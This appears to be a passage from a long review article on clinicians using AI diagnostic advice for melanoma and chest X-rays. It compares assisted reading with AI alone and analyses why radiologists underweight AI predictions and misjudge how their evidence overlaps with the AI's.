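The AI alone was slightly more accurate, but dermatologists using it caught all seven melanomas that it missed, with ten more false alarms. Assisted reading was better if missing a melanoma is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and almost any doctor or patient would consider it far worse than that. The dermatologists also planned to remove 84 harmless moles instead of the 104 they would have removed without the AI.

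The dermatologists and the AI seem to have missed different melanomas. The dermatologists initially missed six but caught them all after seeing the AI's scores, and they still flagged the seven that the AI had scored too low. Assisted reading is meant to work this way. But with only 38 melanomas, the dermatologists' true sensitivity with the AI's help could plausibly be as low as 91%.

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies that collected their cases from patients as they came in. It reports a sensitivity of 78.6% for dermatologists, 80.9% for AI alone and 91.9% for dermatologists with AI. The last figure comes entirely from the study by Winkler and colleagues and appears to be an error. Assisted sensitivity in that study was 100%, and 91.9% is the average of that sensitivity and the specificity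 of 83.7%. Comparing either figure with 80.9% also sets one study against an average of several. It is fairer to compare assisted sensitivity with the sensitivity of AI alone in the same study, which was 81.6%.

### Experts against the best model

Far more studies compare AI with clinicians than test clinicians using AI. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) found eight studies in which AI and clinicians chose among several diagnoses from dermatoscope images. The AI did better in four, about equally well in three and worse in one. Only two of the eight also tested clinicians using AI.

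In 2026 Julien Anriot and colleagues published a comparison of physicians and AI that deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and images of ordinary clinical quality. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 652 physicians sorted cases from a set of 1,117 into nine categories, using a dermatoscope image, at least one ordinary photograph and details of the patient. Physicians with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time, and those with less than a year's experience were right 59.1% of the time. The best AI, a version of PanDerm that used only the dermatoscope image, was right 72.2% of the time.

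The study had no assisted arm, but physicians who overrode the AI every time they disagreed with it would keep their own accuracy. The most experienced group would then finish two points above the AI, and the least experienced 13 points below it.

Experts did not lead when the task was only to classify a lesion as benign or malignant. The AI had a specificity of 94%, against 65% for physicians overall, and its average of sensitivity and specificity was 82%, against 65%. The experts still had the highest sensitivity. A dermatologist might therefore have good reason to override this AI's choice of disease, but less reason to override its judgement that a lesion is malignant.

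### Why the results differ

The studies varied widely in how far the AI outperformed unaided clinicians and in how much of that gap clinicians closed by using it.

| | Clinicians alone | Assisted reading | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, dermatologists with the simulated system | 27% | about 44% | about 83% | about 30% |
| Maron and colleagues | 65.0% | 73.6% | 81.9% | 51% |
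| Winkler and colleagues | 74.1% | 86.4% | 87.7% | 90% |
| *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* | 69% | 80% | 81% | 92% |
| Tschandl and colleagues | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 95% |
| Kim and colleagues | 46.5% | 58.3% | 53.5% | more than all of it |

Assisted readers fell furthest short of the AI's accuracy in the studies where the AI had the largest lead over unassisted readers. This is partly arithmetic, because a more accurate AI is right in a larger share of its disagreements with readers. The six studies differ in almost everything else, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that clinicians don't increase their deference enough when the AI is much better than they are.

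Experience matters mainly because it narrows the gap between a clinician's accuracy and the AI's. In the PanDerm experiment, AI support raised accuracy by 17% among the least skilled clinicians, 12% in the middle group and 6% among the most skilled. Experts have less to gain, and more of their overrides are likely to be right. Yet everyone in the study by Maron and colleagues was a board-certified dermatologist, and more than two-thirds of their overrides on that study's images were wrong.

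Doctors in a clinic can also feel the lesion, ask whether it has changed and compare it with the patient's other moles. Having this information, which the image does not show, may be why the trainees in Korea and the dermatologists studied by Winkler and colleagues overrode the AI so successfully, but neither study tested this by withholding the information. Some evidence suggests that it is only part of the explanation. In *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis*, general practitioners in Catalonia examined 100 consecutive patients with skin problems, and their first diagnosis was right for 64%. An AI given a photograph was right for 39%. Dermatologists given the same photograph remotely were right for 72%, so the AI's low accuracy cannot be due mainly to the lack of an in-person examination.

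Whether an override looks sound depends partly on how the AI's output is converted into a call of benign or malignant. In the Korean clinics, the AI's leading diagnosis identified only 12 of 23 cancers. The same AI's malignancy score caught 22 of them if a medium risk counted as positive, but specificity fell from 93% to 60%. A trainee who overrode the leading diagnosis to call a lesion malignant might therefore have been agreeing with the score. Dermatologists also tend to be more cautious than AI systems. In the three studies in the 2026 review that compared them directly, the AI systems had higher specificity than the dermatologists and usually lower sensitivity. The gap in sensitivity ranged from about 3 points to 45. In the study with the largest gap, the AI caught 9 of 55 melanomas and expert dermatologists caught 34. In another, dermatologists caught 97% of melanomas with a specificity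 of only 29%, while one AI caught 88% with a specificity of 79%. Overrides made out of such caution lower accuracy but can save lives. No such benefit offset the shortfall that Maron and colleagues found, because the dermatologists with AI both missed more melanomas and raised more false alarms than the AI alone.

The choice of lesions may matter most. As *Man, Machine, or Both?* points out, reader studies use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. An AI usually does best on images like those it trained on. When Tschandl and colleagues gave their AI photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, including types of lesion missing from its training, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9%. In Catalonia, 18 of the 100 patients had conditions that the AI had not learned to recognise, so it could not diagnose them correctly.

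Studies in clinics partly share this problem. Nine of the 11 in the 2026 review included only lesions that were pigmented, mole-like or already suspected of being melanoma, and the AI systems' sensitivity ranged from 16% to 100%. A dermatologist who learns to trust an AI on one kind of lesion may therefore trust it too much on another. In the Catalan clinics, a general practitioner who ignored the AI would have been right 25 percentage points more often than one who always followed it, whereas a dermatologist who ignored the AI on the German melanoma images would have been right 17 points less often.

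## 2019 to 2026: radiologists given AI predictions for chest X-rays

In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists has grown since, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. The more common expectation was that a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image would do better than either alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose experiments later challenged this idea, told Radiology Today that it had "seemed obvious" for years.

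Ridley's *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays* describes a 2019 study in which an algorithm classified chest X-rays more accurately than 15 physicians, including chest radiologists. The physicians also improved when they used the algorithm as a second reader.

### Tuberculosis in patients with HIV

*CheXaid* (Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) compared AI-assisted physicians with unassisted physicians and with the AI alone. The AI diagnosed tuberculosis in South African hospital patients with HIV, in whom the disease often looks unusual on an X-ray or does not show at all. It used the X-ray and eight clinical facts, such as temperature and haemoglobin level. Thirteen physicians, mostly generalists rather than radiologists, saw the same clinical facts and read 114 test cases, half with the AI and half without. Laboratory tests for the bacteria provided the reference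 diagnosis, so it did not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray.

| | Physicians alone | Assisted reading | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Specificity | 52% | 61% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% | 79% |

The AI improved the physicians' accuracy slightly, but they remained 14 percentage points less accurate than the AI. Mistaken overrides must therefore have outnumbered correct ones by 14% of all cases, so the physicians rejected at least 18% of the AI's correct reads. They had practised on up to 104 other cases and learned the right answer after each, so unfamiliarity with the AI probably does not fully explain the overrides. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the physicians distrusted the AI or were overconfident. The display may also have contributed, because it showed one of five categories instead of a percentage. The "possible" category covered 40%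 to 60%, so physicians could not always tell whether the AI's estimate was above or below 50%.

All of the AI's lead came from its specificity. The assisted physicians detected slightly more tuberculosis than the AI did, though this could be due to chance. If the difference is real, they would find about 25 more cases than the AI among 1,000 such patients and raise about 150 more false alarms. Their overrides would do more good than harm if missing a case were more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a treatable disease that often kills people with HIV. But the AI's threshold was simply a probability of 50%, and lowering it would have raised the AI's sensitivity too.

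The AI's accuracy also depended heavily on its training. Without the clinical facts, it was right 61% of the time, about as often as the unassisted physicians. The patients came from two earlier studies, and when the researchers trained the AI on one group and tested it on the other, its accuracy was 60–67%. Some of that drop probably reflects the smaller training set. Still, physicians might have lost little by distrusting the AI at a hospital whose patients it had not been trained on.

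### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Professional radiologists might use AI better than generalists do. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in an experiment described in a 2023 paper, which they revised in August 2026. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients to recognise 14 common findings. It was an academic project, but it resembles later commercial products. It worked from images of 320 by 320 pixels, while the radiologists saw the X-rays in high resolution.

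Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for American healthcare providers. The other 33 were staff at Vinmec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals.

Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Varying access to the history tested a common argument for keeping radiologists involved, that they can use information the AI does not have.

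For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings that the researchers had chosen in advance: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

No single procedure could answer every question, so the team ran the experiment in three versions.

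| Radiologists | What each of them read | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, none of them twice | No earlier read to remember | No comparison of one radiologist's reads of the same patient with and without AI |
| 33 (Vinmec) | 60 patients, each in all four conditions, over four sessions | Direct comparison of reads of the same patient | Radiologists might remember the patient or the AI's output |
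| 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then with it | Direct comparison, with no AI output to remember during the unassisted read | A second look might change the answer without any help from AI |

In all three versions, each radiologist worked both with and without AI. Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so comparing a group with AI to a group without it would have required many more radiologists, at a cost of $7.50 to $13 per case.

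The Vinmec radiologists had a washout period of at least two weeks between sessions to limit the effect of memory. This seems to have worked, since their answers moved towards the AI's when they could see its output but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Before starting, participants watched a video, read about CheXpert's accuracy and studied 50 example X-rays with its output. They also had to answer questions about the task correctly. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate. Outside Vietnam, some randomly chosen participants could win a $120 bonus, with a higher chance of winning the closer their probability estimates were to the reference standard. The bonus did not significantly change their accuracy or the effect of AI.

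Participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, so low skill or lack of effort is unlikely to explain the results.

### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its probability with a radiologist's estimate reached 0.88, which would be higher than the AUC of 86% of them. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information that the AI's did not, and a radiologist who weighed both well could have done slightly better than the AI alone.

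Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured radiologists' performance by the distance between the probability a radiologist reported and the correct answer, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. A radiologist who reports 30% when the finding is absent has an error of 0.30. The average error was 0.226 when radiologists had only the X-ray.

When the radiologists saw the AI's output, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their average error rose by 0.003, a change too small to distinguish from zero. They also took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%, a small but statistically significant change.

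On average, the gains and losses from AI assistance cancelled out. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, giving a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw its output became more accurate. When its probability was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that the finding was absent.

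Seeing an AI prediction can make a radiologist less accurate. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of an airspace opacity, sees an AI prediction of 40%, and moves up to 20%. If there is no opacity, the radiologist's error has doubled. Someone who knew exactly how much weight to give the AI prediction would not lose accuracy on average by seeing it, so the losses show that the radiologists misjudged that weight.

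When the AI was confidently negative, it was more accurate alone than the radiologists who could see its output, so they should have moved their assessments closer to its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI and would have done better to ignore it. Mistaken overrides were therefore only part of the problem. The experiment does not give a simple count of overrides because the AI produced probabilities rather than verdicts.

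The radiologists' follow-up decisions matched the reference standard 73% of the time across all conditions, which understates how well they did. Only about 15% of the possible findings were present according to the standard, so never recommending follow-up would have matched it 85% of the time. The radiologists recommended follow-up in 31% of cases. Their choices imply that a typical radiologist considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm, so many of the extra recommendations were probably deliberate caution.

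### How far the result depends on the expert panel

The experiment's main weakness is its reference standard. Five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, read the same X-rays and histories as the participants. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%, but for about 30% of the judgements in the main analysis, that average was statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

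Agarwal and colleagues point out that many chest findings have no definitive test and that the FDA often accepts similar panels when it evaluates medical AI. Averaging across the five experts cancels out many individual errors, even when the experts differ in skill, but it cannot remove an error that all five share. Discussion might have helped with some of the remaining errors, since *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* reports that panels of radiologists who reviewed their disagreements agreed more often and missed fewer findings of some kinds.

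The researchers repeated the analysis with other standards, including some based on the majority view of the participants, excluding the radiologist being assessed. The last column below shows the effect of AI on radiologists who did not see the clinical history. A positive number means they became less accurate.

| Reference standard | Share of radiologists less accurate than the AI | Change in average error with AI |
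|---|---|---|
| Five experts, average above 50% | 78% | +0.003 |
| Five experts, average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 |
| Five experts' average probability, no cut-off | not applicable | −0.006 |
| Participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 |
| Participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 |

Assistance did not improve accuracy much under any of these standards. The largest improvement reduced error by 0.006, or about 3% of the average. Agarwal and colleagues report that assistance still helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. But on the clear cases, the benefit of clinical history was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

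The AI also may not have been more accurate than most of the radiologists. When the participants' majority view was taken as the correct answer, the AI outperformed fewer than half of them. If that standard is closer to the truth, the radiologists had less to gain from following the AI, and their reluctance was more reasonable than the headline result suggests.

The experts considered 14.7% of the possible findings present, the participants 11.0%, and the two groups agreed on 89% of all judgements. These figures imply that the participants' majority confirmed only about half of the findings that the experts saw, which is troubling. The participants' majority may be the worse standard, because it builds in any habits that they share, but nobody can tell from the images alone which group was right about the other half.

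The AI's rank among radiologists also varied by finding. Even by the experts' standard, it beat 89% of radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 43% at detecting pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. A radiologist who trusted the AI equally on both would have relied on it too much for pneumothorax or too little for atelectasis.

### An experiment in which assistance helped

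Assisted reading produced a much better result with an AI now sold by Harrison.ai, an Australian company. In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) trained the AI on 821,681 images from Australia, Europe and the United States. Twenty radiologists then read 2,568 cases for 127 findings, with and without the AI, with a three-month washout period between the two readings.

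The radiologists' average AUC across the findings rose from 0.713 to 0.808 with the AI's help. They improved significantly on 102 findings and did not get worse on any. These results are strong evidence that AI can help radiologists, and they differ sharply from the result with CheXpert.

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.957, and using it closed only about 39% of the gap between the radiologists and the AI. Seah and colleagues compared the AI statistically with unassisted radiologists, and it beat them on 117 of the 124 findings it could predict. Its lead over the assisted radiologists was also far too large to be due to chance. Like the dermatologists who used a simulated system, the radiologists improved with the help of a very accurate AI but still performed far worse than it did.

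The long list of findings may explain part of the improvement. A radiologist looking for 127 things can easily forget one or leave out something minor, and the AI's output would serve as a reminder. Reminders could help less in the CheXpert experiment, which focused on two broad findings that no chest radiologist would forget to check. The unassisted score may also have been low because the list included minor findings that radiologists would not normally report. If so, the AI's lead would be smaller in everyday practice.

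AI assistance also helped in a smaller study, *Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19 diagnosis in external validation study*, in which eight radiologists sorted chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Their average accuracy without AI was 69.6%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. With its help, they became significantly better at telling COVID-19 from the other two. Because the AI was only slightly more accurate than the unaided radiologists, they could do about as well as it did without deferring to it much.

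### Chest X-ray AI without a radiologist

CheXpert is now seven years old, and radiologists might have good reason to treat a current system differently. How AI alone compares with radiologists still depends heavily on the product and the test. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology* tested eight commercial AI systems against 204 radiologists from 11 countries on chest X-rays and mammograms. The AI systems had an AUC of 0.87 and detected 71% of the abnormal cases, compared with 0.96 and 91% for the radiologists, with similar specificity. On chest X-rays, the AI systems were non-inferior to the radiologists, meaning that any shortfall was within a margin the researchers considered acceptable.

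Cid, Macpherson and colleagues (2023) found that their AI performed about as well as the clinicians who had originally reported the images (*Development and validation of open-source deep neural networks for comprehensive chest x-ray*). *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an opinion article sceptical of fully autonomous medical AI, credits ChestLink, a European-certified product, with a sensitivity of 99.9% in chest X-ray screening, a figure that means little without the specificity.

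Newer systems cover more of the radiologist's work. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray products built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The product helps detect and locate abnormalities. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes an experimental system from the company Aidoc that drafts whole reports. Aidoc has studied it on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, with a specialist judging reports without knowing which were written with the AI's help. The study tests assisted reading rather than the AI alone.

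Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that an AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays found 209 cancers that doctors had not diagnosed, or about one in every 2,400 X-rays. The value of such a search depends on how many false alarms it produces for each cancer it finds.

High scores on chest X-ray tests can be misleading, however. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that models that take both images and text can sometimes manage without the X-ray. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar said that no general medical AI could yet handle the range of tasks that a senior trainee does.

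A more accurate AI would probably help radiologists more than CheXpert did, if they used it in the same way. It would usually give fewer of the uncertain probabilities that made radiologists less accurate. But if radiologists moved only 18% closer to its answers, they would also fall further behind the AI alone, much as they did in the study by Seah and colleagues.

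## Why clinicians misjudge AI advice: underweighting, shared errors and overconfidence

The radiologists who saw CheXpert's predictions moved their estimates towards them but became no more accurate on average. Distrust alone cannot explain this, because people who only partly follow good advice should still gain a little from it. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement. The results suggest that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (automation neglect) and also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray (signal dependence neglect).

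### How a reader should combine two opinions

The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/4, or −1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of +1.39. On this scale, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, adds a positive number for evidence that a disease is present and a negative number for evidence that it is absent.

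For a reader who has seen the AI's prediction, the model is:

**final log-odds = *b* × the AI's evidence + *d* × the reader's own log-odds**

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts as the AI's evidence only the information that the prediction adds to what the reader already has. A reader shows automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias when *b* is larger.

Signal dependence neglect means treating an AI prediction as independent of what the reader has already seen. This error is separate from how much weight the reader then gives the prediction. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint cloudy patch, and the AI then gives a high probability of an airspace opacity. Much of that probability may come from the same patch, so it should change the radiologist's estimate less than an equally informative blood test would. A radiologist who ignores the overlap counts the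 prediction as entirely new evidence.

Suppose that 10% of patients have some finding, and that for one patient the radiologist estimates a 20% chance of it and the AI estimates 80%. Both estimates already include the 10% base rate, so the radiologist has to subtract the base rate's log-odds once when adding the log-odds of the two estimates. The AI's log-odds are +1.39 and the base rate's are −2.20, so the AI's evidence alone amounts to 3.58 units (calculated before rounding). Suppose also that, because this evidence overlaps with what the radiologist has already seen, it adds only 1.5 units.

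| Reader | Final log-odds | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 1.5 − 1.39 = 0.11 | 53% |
| Reader who gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap | 3.58 − 1.39 = 2.19 | 90% |
| Typical radiologist in the experiment | 0.26 × 3.58 − 0.88 × 1.39 = −0.29 | 43% |

The last row uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. In this example, the radiologist's two mistakes partly cancel. Ignoring the overlap inflates the AI's evidence from 1.5 units to 3.58, and the low weight then shrinks it to 0.93, which leaves the final estimate ten points too low. If a positive read were anything above 50%, this radiologist would override the AI where an ideal reader would follow it.

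The mistakes do not always offset each other so well. If the AI had really added only 0.5 units, the right answer would have been 29%, and the same final estimate of 43% would have been too high.

### Estimating the weights

To estimate *b* and *d*, the team needed each radiologist's assessment of the same patient with and without AI. Two of the experiment's three versions provided this, giving 11,420 pairs of assessments from 68 radiologists.

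It is hard to measure what the AI adds to a radiologist's own information, because nobody can record everything a radiologist notices in an image. The team trained a machine-learning model to predict the expert panel's answer from both the radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions. The model's output serves as an estimate of what an ideal reader would conclude, and subtracting the radiologist's own log-odds from the model's gives the AI's contribution. This works only if the unaided estimates capture whatever the radiologist saw that the AI also used. Radiologists may also read the same X-ray slightly differently on another day, so the team used other radiologists' reads of the same patient to correct for that noise.

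Agarwal and colleagues then compared three accounts of what radiologists do. The table's last column measures how badly each fits the data.

| Overlap that radiologists allow for | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Between the AI's prediction and their own view of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Between the AI's predictions and their own views of all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

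The first account fits far better than the other two, and statistical tests rejected both in its favour (p < 0.001 for each). A different estimation method gave the same result, with the same weights. In all three accounts, *b* is well below *d*. Pooling all the specific findings for which the AI gave predictions also favoured the first account, with *b* again at 0.26 and *d* at 1.07. The team had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the experiment's main results.

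The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 treat the radiologists' stated probabilities as accurate, but those probabilities averaged 23%, while the panel considered the findings present only 15% of the time. The team therefore repeated the analysis after converting the unaided estimates to match how often the panel actually found disease. The account that ignored overlap still fitted best, although all three fitted much worse than before. But *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, so in this version radiologists discounted the AI's evidence and their own about equally, and their final estimates were too close to 50%.

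The model also describes only the radiologists' answers, not their reasoning. A radiologist with a low *b* may have reasoned badly, or may have reasoned well from a false belief about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on this. The study's instructions included figures on the AI's accuracy, but such figures don't show how much the AI adds to what a radiologist can already see in the same image. Both mistakes also appear in experiments outside medicine, in which people underreact to what others know and overlook that their sources are related.

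### Why underweighting alone does no harm

A hypothetical radiologist whose only fault is giving the AI too little weight (*d* = 1, *b* = 0.26, with full allowance for the overlap) starts at 20%. The AI's read is worth 1.5 units, which would take an ideal reader to 53%. This radiologist adds only 0.39 units and finishes at 27%, which is too low but better than staying at 20%.

The same holds for any numbers. When *b* is between 0 and 1, the reader's answer always falls between the starting point and the ideal reader's answer. If the reader crosses the threshold for recommending follow-up, the ideal reader crosses it too, so an ideal reader would also change every decision that the AI changes. A change may still turn out badly, because good evidence is sometimes misleading, but on average seeing the advice cannot make the reader's decisions worse.

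A reader who underweights AI advice could still be much less accurate than the AI alone. Underweighting can explain why assisted readers are less accurate than the AI, as many dermatologists were, but not why seeing an AI's output would make someone less accurate than before. Overweighting can have that effect, because the reader may adjust too far toward the AI's output and overshoot the right answer.

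Strictly, the guarantee holds only if *d* is exactly 1. A radiologist with a *d* of 0.88 who starts at 10% moves up to 13% even when the AI adds no information. That shift is small, but it could change a decision that was close to the threshold.

### How ignoring the overlap misleads

Signal dependence neglect can push a reader's estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist might notice a patch and put the chance of an opacity at 30%. The AI also predicts 30%, and the base rate is again 10%. On its own, the AI's prediction is 1.35 units of evidence for an opacity, because it is three times the base rate.

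But the AI may usually give much higher predictions when a patch like this one is a real opacity. In that case, its prediction of 30% is a reason for doubt. If that prediction should lower the log-odds by 0.5, an ideal reader would drop from 30% to 21%, while a radiologist with the estimated weights would rise to 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how a reader who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI. The table shows the change in error, where error is the distance between the final estimate and the panel's answer. Negative numbers are improvements.

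| Response of a reader who ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change for the actual radiologists | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists improved only in the group where ignoring the overlap does no harm. Weighting each change by its share of assessments gives an overall change in error of about +0.002, in line with the experiment's finding that AI made almost no difference on average. The same calculation for an ideal reader gives −0.077, a reduction equal to about a third of the radiologists' average error. Some of that improvement would probably come from correcting the radiologists' own estimates, not from the AI.

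The model gets the direction right in all three groups but is less accurate about the size. In the first group it implies an improvement of 0.018, about a fifth of the real one.

Signal dependence neglect also explains why the AI's uncertain predictions did the most harm. With a base rate of about 15%, a prediction of 30% or 50% looks like evidence of disease when taken on its own. Radiologists who saw predictions between 20% and 60% raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them. A model with only automation neglect wrongly implies that the radiologists would have lowered them too. The harm remained when the team recalibrated the radiologists' estimates, so their tendency to state high probabilities doesn't fully explain it.

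AI predictions close to zero are less likely to mislead. They are usually evidence against the finding even after accounting for the overlap, so a radiologist who ignores the overlap still tends to move in the right direction.

Some mistaken overrides may therefore come from giving the AI's prediction too much weight. If the operating point is 50%, a prediction of 30% is a negative read. A radiologist who treats that 30% as a warning and calls the finding present has overridden the AI because of its output. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more could make the problem worse.

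### Who benefits, and whether they know their limits

The estimated weights are averages. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated them separately for each radiologist, the weights varied but clustered around those averages. With AI, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate on the two main findings. About half would appear to improve even if AI made no difference to anyone, so that figure alone doesn't show that some radiologists use AI well.

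In 2024 members of the same team analysed 140 of the radiologists and found that years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who gained from AI advice. Unaided accuracy was not a reliable guide either. But in the dermatology experiments, less experienced clinicians usually gained the most. The less experienced groups in those experiments often included trainees or general practitioners, whereas everyone in the chest X-ray experiment was a professional radiologist.

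In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) examined whether radiologists knew how accurate they were. The reanalysis covers all 227 radiologists and converts their probabilities for 15 findings into yes-or-no answers, so a 20% chance counts as a "no" with 80% confidence. A radiologist who averages 95% confidence but is right 90% of the time has a calibration gap of five points.

Radiologists' average accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI than similarly accurate colleagues. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 points less than colleagues with similar calibration.

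When Martin measured a radiologist's gain on a patient, he left that patient out of his estimates of the radiologist's unaided accuracy and calibration. Otherwise, one unusually poor unaided read would have both lowered the radiologist's measured accuracy and inflated the gain.

These are associations, and do not show that better calibration would make a radiologist use AI better. They are also fragile:

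- Without an adjustment for accuracy, calibration had no link with the benefit from AI. The coefficients imply that the two traits have a correlation of about 0.7, so the result depends heavily on the minority of radiologists who were accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse.
- Taken separately, only one of the experiment's three versions showed a statistically significant link with calibration. It had 35 radiologists, who always saw the AI's output on a second look at the same patient.
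- Most of the 15 findings are rare. The panel's figures imply that answering "no" every time would have been right about 94% of the time, more often than the radiologists were. A radiologist who counts as accurate here may mainly be one who reports few findings that the panel thought absent.

The link held when Martin replaced the panel's answers with the other participants' average views, so it does not depend entirely on the five experts. But the calibration gap includes both overconfidence and underconfidence, so the link can't be attributed to overconfidence alone. On a measure that separates the two, more confident radiologists gained less from AI, but this could have been due to chance.

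Overconfidence had a clearer role in the experiment that inspired Martin's analysis. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026) reports an experiment in which 732 online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, and seeing its output raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Even so, 68% of those who saw it would have been more accurate if they had always copied it.

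About 80% of the participants were overconfident when working alone. More confident participants were at a particular disadvantage on photographs that the AI had judged correctly, which is consistent with more mistaken overrides, while less confident participants were at a disadvantage where the AI was wrong. Among participants of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. Participants who were inaccurate but well calibrated gained the most, nearly ten points.

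The two studies agree, which is encouraging, but Martin is an author of both, and guessing ages requires no medical skill. The results from the German dermatologists who compared melanomas with moles are consistent with the same explanation, since their confidence was a poor indicator of which answers they should keep.

Neither study changed anyone's calibration. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) changed it in an experiment outside medical imaging and found that participants then relied on AI more appropriately.

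### Information that the AI lacks

Clinicians may also discount an AI's read because they have information the AI lacks, such as a patient's history or an earlier mammogram. Many of their overrides would then be sound, since that information can rightly outweigh the read. In the CheXpert experiment, the clinical history made radiologists more accurate, and all of them had been told that the AI used only the X-ray.

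But radiologists' estimates were about equally far from the AI's whether or not they could see the history, and the AI's average effect on their accuracy was much the same. A preference for relying on the history therefore does not explain why they made so little use of the AI. They may still have overestimated what they could see in the image itself, which they viewed at a much higher resolution than the AI did.

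### Output without reasons

Most image-reading AI gives a mark, a diagnosis or a probability without explaining it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed how radiologists dealt with such unexplained results in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI to look for lung cancer and breast cancer and to assess bone age (how mature a skeleton is). In all three, the AI's unexplained results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgement and made the radiologist less certain.

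Only the lung radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account. When it marked a spot they had not flagged, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices and looked at earlier scans for comparison. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, accepted two and rejected the third. When the AI was out of service, another set the case aside and waited, then reluctantly finished the report without it.

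The breast radiologists did not investigate the marks in this way or use them in their final decisions. One complained that a marked area looked just like tissue elsewhere in the breast, "which is perfectly normal".

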